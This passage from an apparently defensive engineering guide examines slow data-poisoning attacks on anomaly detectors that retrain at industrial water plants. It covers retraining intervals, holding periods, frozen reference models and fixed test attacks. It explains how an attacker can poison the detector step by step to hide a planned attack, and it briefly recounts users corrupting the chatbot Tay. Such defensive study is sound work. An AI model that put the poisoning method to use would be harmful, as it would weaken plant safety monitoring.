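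Training data can also be contaminated by accident. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, wrongly timed attack periods and careless merging of exported files. The table shows six of the eleven detectors in their August 2026 study. The largest loss is each detector's worst result across all types of contamination and all amounts, from 1% to 10% of the clean training pool.

| Detector | F1, clean data | Attack data missed, clean data | Largest loss of F1 | Training time |
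|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 140 s |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 37 s |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 117 s |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 17 s |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 4.5 s |

(A recurrent autoencoder processes readings in order. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a reading's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest.)

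Randomly chosen attack readings making up 1% of the pool cut the recurrent autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.440. For the detectors that judge single readings, 1% is about 2,770 readings, or 46 minutes of data at SWaT's rate of one reading per second.

The stable detectors are weaker on clean data, so a plant that uses one gets worse detection whenever its data has not been poisoned. Even if contamination always caused the largest loss in the table, the recurrent autoencoder would have a higher expected score than PCA unless the chance of contamination exceeded about 17%. But the expected score is a poor guide when an attacker chooses what to hide. Since PCA trains in under two seconds, a plant could run it alongside a neural detector and investigate when only one of them raises an alert. Ozbek and colleagues did not test this combination.

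Their results are limited because they used one dataset and tuned some detectors much more than others. PCA might also be less stable against poison designed for it. The contaminating readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often close together in time. This particularly disadvantages detectors that look for near neighbours, because an attack reading in the test can have an almost identical reading in the training set that is treated as normal.

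Ozbek and colleagues gave the detectors another advantage by setting each alert threshold on clean data with labelled attacks, which a plant rarely has. They also chose the final neural detectors partly for how well they performed under one type of contamination, but their performance still fell a lot.

### How often to retrain

If each retraining gives the attacker one step, retraining less often makes the attack take longer. A plant should therefore retrain only as often as drift requires, although a skilled attacker may fit more than one step into a long interval between retrainings.

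Drift sets a limit on how old the training data can become. Suppose normal residuals peak at b just after training, and drift adds d a week. The plant retrains every R weeks on a window of W weeks and holds new data back for H weeks before using them. Just before the next retraining, the middle of the window is H + R + W/2 weeks old. If the detector behaves roughly like an average, the plant avoids constant false alarms as long as

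b + d × (H + R + W/2) < threshold

With b = 0.03 and d = 0.002 (invented values), the data can be up to 35 weeks old at a threshold of 0.1 but only 10 weeks old at 0.05. A 12-week window uses up six of those 10 weeks, leaving four for the holding period and the interval combined. A low threshold can therefore force a plant to retrain more often, which cancels some of the threshold's benefit.

A shorter training window removes poison sooner. If an attacker adds one poisoned sample every four weeks, a 12-week window never holds more than three. This might stop an attack that needs five, but Kravchik and colleagues kept all the poison in the training set, so their counts do not show whether it would. The backbone experiment shows that a short window alone is not enough, because each poisoned detector let in stronger poison for the next one.

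When Kravchik and colleagues drew a fixed number of samples at random from the old and new data, instead of always using the most recent old data, the attacker needed more poison, though their overall findings did not change. In a plant, random sampling from a long archive would also keep old poison in use for longer.

### Holding new data back

A holding period gives staff time to find false readings before the detector learns from them. It also slows the attacker, who cannot take the next step until the detector has been trained on the previous one. If a plant retrains every four weeks and holds data back for eight, each step takes about 12 weeks. A four-step campaign then takes about 48 weeks instead of 16.

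A holding period also slows recovery. With a 12-week window and no holding period, the last poison leaves the training set at most 16 weeks after the attacker stops. An eight-week hold extends this limit to 24 weeks. It also makes the detector slower to follow real changes.

The holding period does little good unless staff use it to check the data. They can compare sensor readings with hand measurements, laboratory results, calibration records and flow balances as these arrive. If a check fails, they should exclude all of that sensor's readings since its last successful check, because they do not know when the false readings began.

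Software can help with the search. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a method for network traffic in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The method trains several models on different parts of the data and uses their votes to decide what to remove. In a plant, each part could be one week. With 13 weekly models, an attacker would have to corrupt seven to control the majority. An attacker who falsifies a sensor every week could still do this, and a week provides little data for training a model of a whole plant.

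In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tried to separate backdoored samples from merely unfamiliar ones. They replaced more and more of a sample's important features with values from other samples and measured how much the classifier's malware score changed. The score should change most for backdoored samples, because the replacement destroys the trigger. In one test on network traffic, it changed by about 225% for backdoored samples, about 150% for an application absent from the training data, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. An older method that looked only for poison misjudged 72% of samples when it had to handle the unfamiliar application.

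Yudin and colleagues' result is encouraging for network and malware detectors, but they tested only backdoors in classifiers. In a plant, slow poison does not have to contain a trigger, and exchanging values between readings would break the physical relationships that the detector relies on.

### A frozen model and fixed test attacks

A detector that retrains on recent plant data can also adapt to an attacker's gradual changes, so engineers need a fixed reference. One option is to keep an earlier model, trained on data from sensors that staff had just checked, and run it unchanged alongside the current one. Suppose an attacker shifts a reading by 0.3% of its range a day. If the current detector retrains every four weeks, the reading may never be more than 8.4% of its range away from the latest training data. After 34 days, it is more than 10% away from the data used to train the frozen model,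 and the gap keeps growing.

The frozen model will also flag ordinary drift. Zizzo and colleagues' detector flagged almost everything after two and a half years, so operators can't rely on a frozen model for alarms in the long term. Engineers can instead review its residuals at each retraining and try to explain any steady rise. They should replace the frozen model only after another check of the sensors, because a model that is replaced automatically would also follow the attacker, though more slowly.

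A fixed set of test attacks directly measures what the attacker wants to change, which is whether the model detects attacks. Kravchik and colleagues created their water-system attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, and a plant can do the same to test a new model without interfering with the process. The set might include readings for each tank that are too low and too high by several amounts. A new model has to detect every attack in the set before it enters service.

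Engineers should record the residual for each test attack as well as a pass or fail, because gradual poisoning reduces the residual on the planned attack before it hides the attack completely. They should compare each residual with that of the frozen model, since comparing it only with the previous model can miss a slow decline. If the rule allows a 5% fall at each retraining, the residual can go from 0.5 to below a threshold of 0.2 in 18 retrainings without breaking the rule.

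When a detector's test result gets worse, retraining it with a different week of data left out each time can show which week is responsible. NIST describes a similar method, which excludes a sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. With 12 weeks of data and 140 seconds per training run, the check takes about half an hour. It may fail if the poison is spread so evenly that no single week matters much.

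Test attacks cover only the false readings that engineers thought of. They are also harder to make realistic when controllers respond, as the chemical plant experiments showed. An attacker who obtained the test attacks could plan around them, so they should be kept off the control network.

### Provenance, rollback and planned changes

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to them afterwards. A plant can store a digital fingerprint of each day's readings and log every later correction. If someone alters the archived readings, the readings will no longer match their fingerprint, unless the attacker can alter the fingerprints too. This protects against a break-in at the historian but not against false readings from a sensor, because a fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the readings since they arrived.

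Rollback means returning to an earlier model after discovering poison. The plant has to keep old models for at least as long as a campaign could last and remove the poisoned data, or the next rebuild will learn the poison again. To estimate when the campaign began, engineers can run a recording of the discovered attack through every stored model and look for where the attack's residual starts to fall. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the training samples behind it. The restored model will be out of date and will probably raise more false alarms until the plant has enough clean data for a new one.

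Planned changes need their own procedure, because a new pump or set point can make the detector flag normal data. Waiting out the usual holding period gives operators weeks of false alarms, but admitting all the flagged data at once lets an attacker add poison at the same time. A reasonable compromise is to check the sensors before and after the work, admit early only the data from signals that the change should affect, and run all the test attacks on the new model.

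### Tested and untested measures

The table separates measures with experimental support from those inferred only from how poisoning works. A plant should test the inferred measures on its own recordings before relying on them.

| Measure | Support against slow poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Tests on SWaT | Less room for drift |
| Longer sequences | Tests on artificial and recorded signals | F1 lower by about 0.02 |
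| Two sequence lengths together | One test on artificial signals | More false alarms |
| Random mix of old and new data | Tested, with few details reported | Old poison can stay longer |
| PCA or one-class SVM | SWaT tests of sudden contamination only | More missed attacks on clean data |
| Less frequent retraining | Reasoning | More false alarms from drift |
| Delayed admission | Reasoning | Slower adaptation and recovery |
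| Frozen model and fixed test attacks | Reasoning | Engineers' time |
| Provenance and rollback | Reasoning | Storage and record-keeping |

ANTIDOTE, the robust version of PCA, did face poison that grew over several weeks, but only in artificial network traffic.

### Official guidance

NIST explicitly recognises that retraining industrial detectors to follow drift exposes them to poisoning. But it lists this under availability poisoning, which damages a model's performance in general, and says standard performance measures usually reveal such damage.

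That classification could mislead plant engineers. The poisoning attack that Kravchik and colleagues developed hides one planned attack and causes no alerts during normal operation. It fits better under targeted poisoning, which NIST describes as "notoriously challenging to defend against". The detector's overall score may hardly change when it stops detecting one attack, especially on data like SWaT's, where one long attack dominates the score. Engineers therefore need a separate result for each test attack.

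Against targeted poisoning, NIST recommends access controls, checks on the training data, and records of the data's provenance and integrity. It also cites real attacks that relied on later updates to systems already in service, though none involved a plant. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a malware-sharing platform so that a detection service would misclassify it.

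*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) focuses more on daily operation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine represent seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes. The document warns that changes in production can make a model less accurate, that false alarms distract operators, and that operators who rely too much on AI may miss whatever it misses.

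CISA's overview of risks lists model drift separately from manipulated data. It refers readers to monitoring and oversight for drift, and to secure development, careful integration and testing for manipulation. A plant has to plan for both together because, as NIST states, the retraining that corrects drift can also let in poisoned data.

CISA also warns that an attacker can use centralised operational data to plan a more precise attack. Rollback needs an archive of readings, models and test results in one place, so that archive should have its own access controls and be kept separate from the control network.

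### A retraining policy for a water plant

Suppose a plant has ten storage tanks and runs two detectors, one using sequences of 2 readings and the other sequences of 30, both with a threshold of 0.1. As in the earlier example, normal residuals peak at 0.03 and drift adds 0.002 a week.

| When | What staff do |
|---|---|
| At the start | Calibrate the sensors, measure every tank by hand, train and freeze a reference model, and record its residual on each test attack |
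| Every day | Compare each tank's level with its inflow and outflow, and investigate mismatches |
| Every week | Measure two tanks by hand |
| Every four weeks | Rebuild both detectors from scratch on data between 8 and 20 weeks old, then run the test attacks |
| After a planned change | Check the affected sensors, admit their new data early, and run the test attacks |
| Every year | Repeat the calibration and replace the reference model |

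Just before a retraining, the middle of the window is 18 weeks old, so normal residuals should peak at about 0.066, which leaves some margin below the threshold. If drift were twice as fast, the peak would be 0.102, and the plant would have to shorten the holding period or accept a higher threshold.

In July, the newest training data date from May, so they don't reflect the current season. The plant therefore adds four weeks of checked data from the same season of the previous year. Any poison the checks missed in those weeks re-enters the training data a year later, which is another reason to run the test attacks every time.

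The flow balance catches sudden tampering but can miss a slow shift, which a hand measurement would reveal. Suppose a tank has a surface of 100 square metres, and 200 cubic metres of water flow in and out every hour. If the sensor suddenly reads half a metre too low, the balance is off by 50 cubic metres. Two flow meters with errors of 1% can explain at most 8 cubic metres in two hours, so the mismatch stands out. But over a full day, the same errors can add up to 96 cubic metres, or almost a metre of water, which could hide a slow shift. If staff measure two tanks a week by hand, they check every tank once every five weeks, well within the holding period.

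Kravchik and colleagues needed eight poisoned samples to hide the easiest to hide of the three SWaT attacks they tried, using sequences of 30 and a threshold of 0.1. At 12 weeks a step, eight samples take about 96 weeks, compared with 32 weeks without the holding period. If each sample has a 30% chance of failing a check before the detector learns from it, the whole campaign has a 6% chance of getting through. An attacker who needed only one sample would have a 70% chance, so the policy depends on how many samples it takes to poison the detector as well as on the delay.

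Suppose engineers retrain the detector in week 36 and run the test attacks. On one attack, in which tank 4 reads too low, the new model's residual is 0.41, which is 18% below the reference model's 0.50. The plant's limit is a 10% fall, so the engineers keep the current model in service. They retrain the new model several times, leaving out a different week each time, and trace most of the fall to weeks 25 and 27. The flow records for those weeks don't match the level sensor's readings, and a technician finds that someone has tampered with the sensor's cable. The engineers remove all the sensor's data since its last successful check and rebuild the model.

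If the flow records had agreed with the sensor, tank 4 would really have been running lower. The engineers would then have had to choose between a detector that is less sensitive to false low readings in that tank and one that keeps raising alarms about the tank's new normal level.
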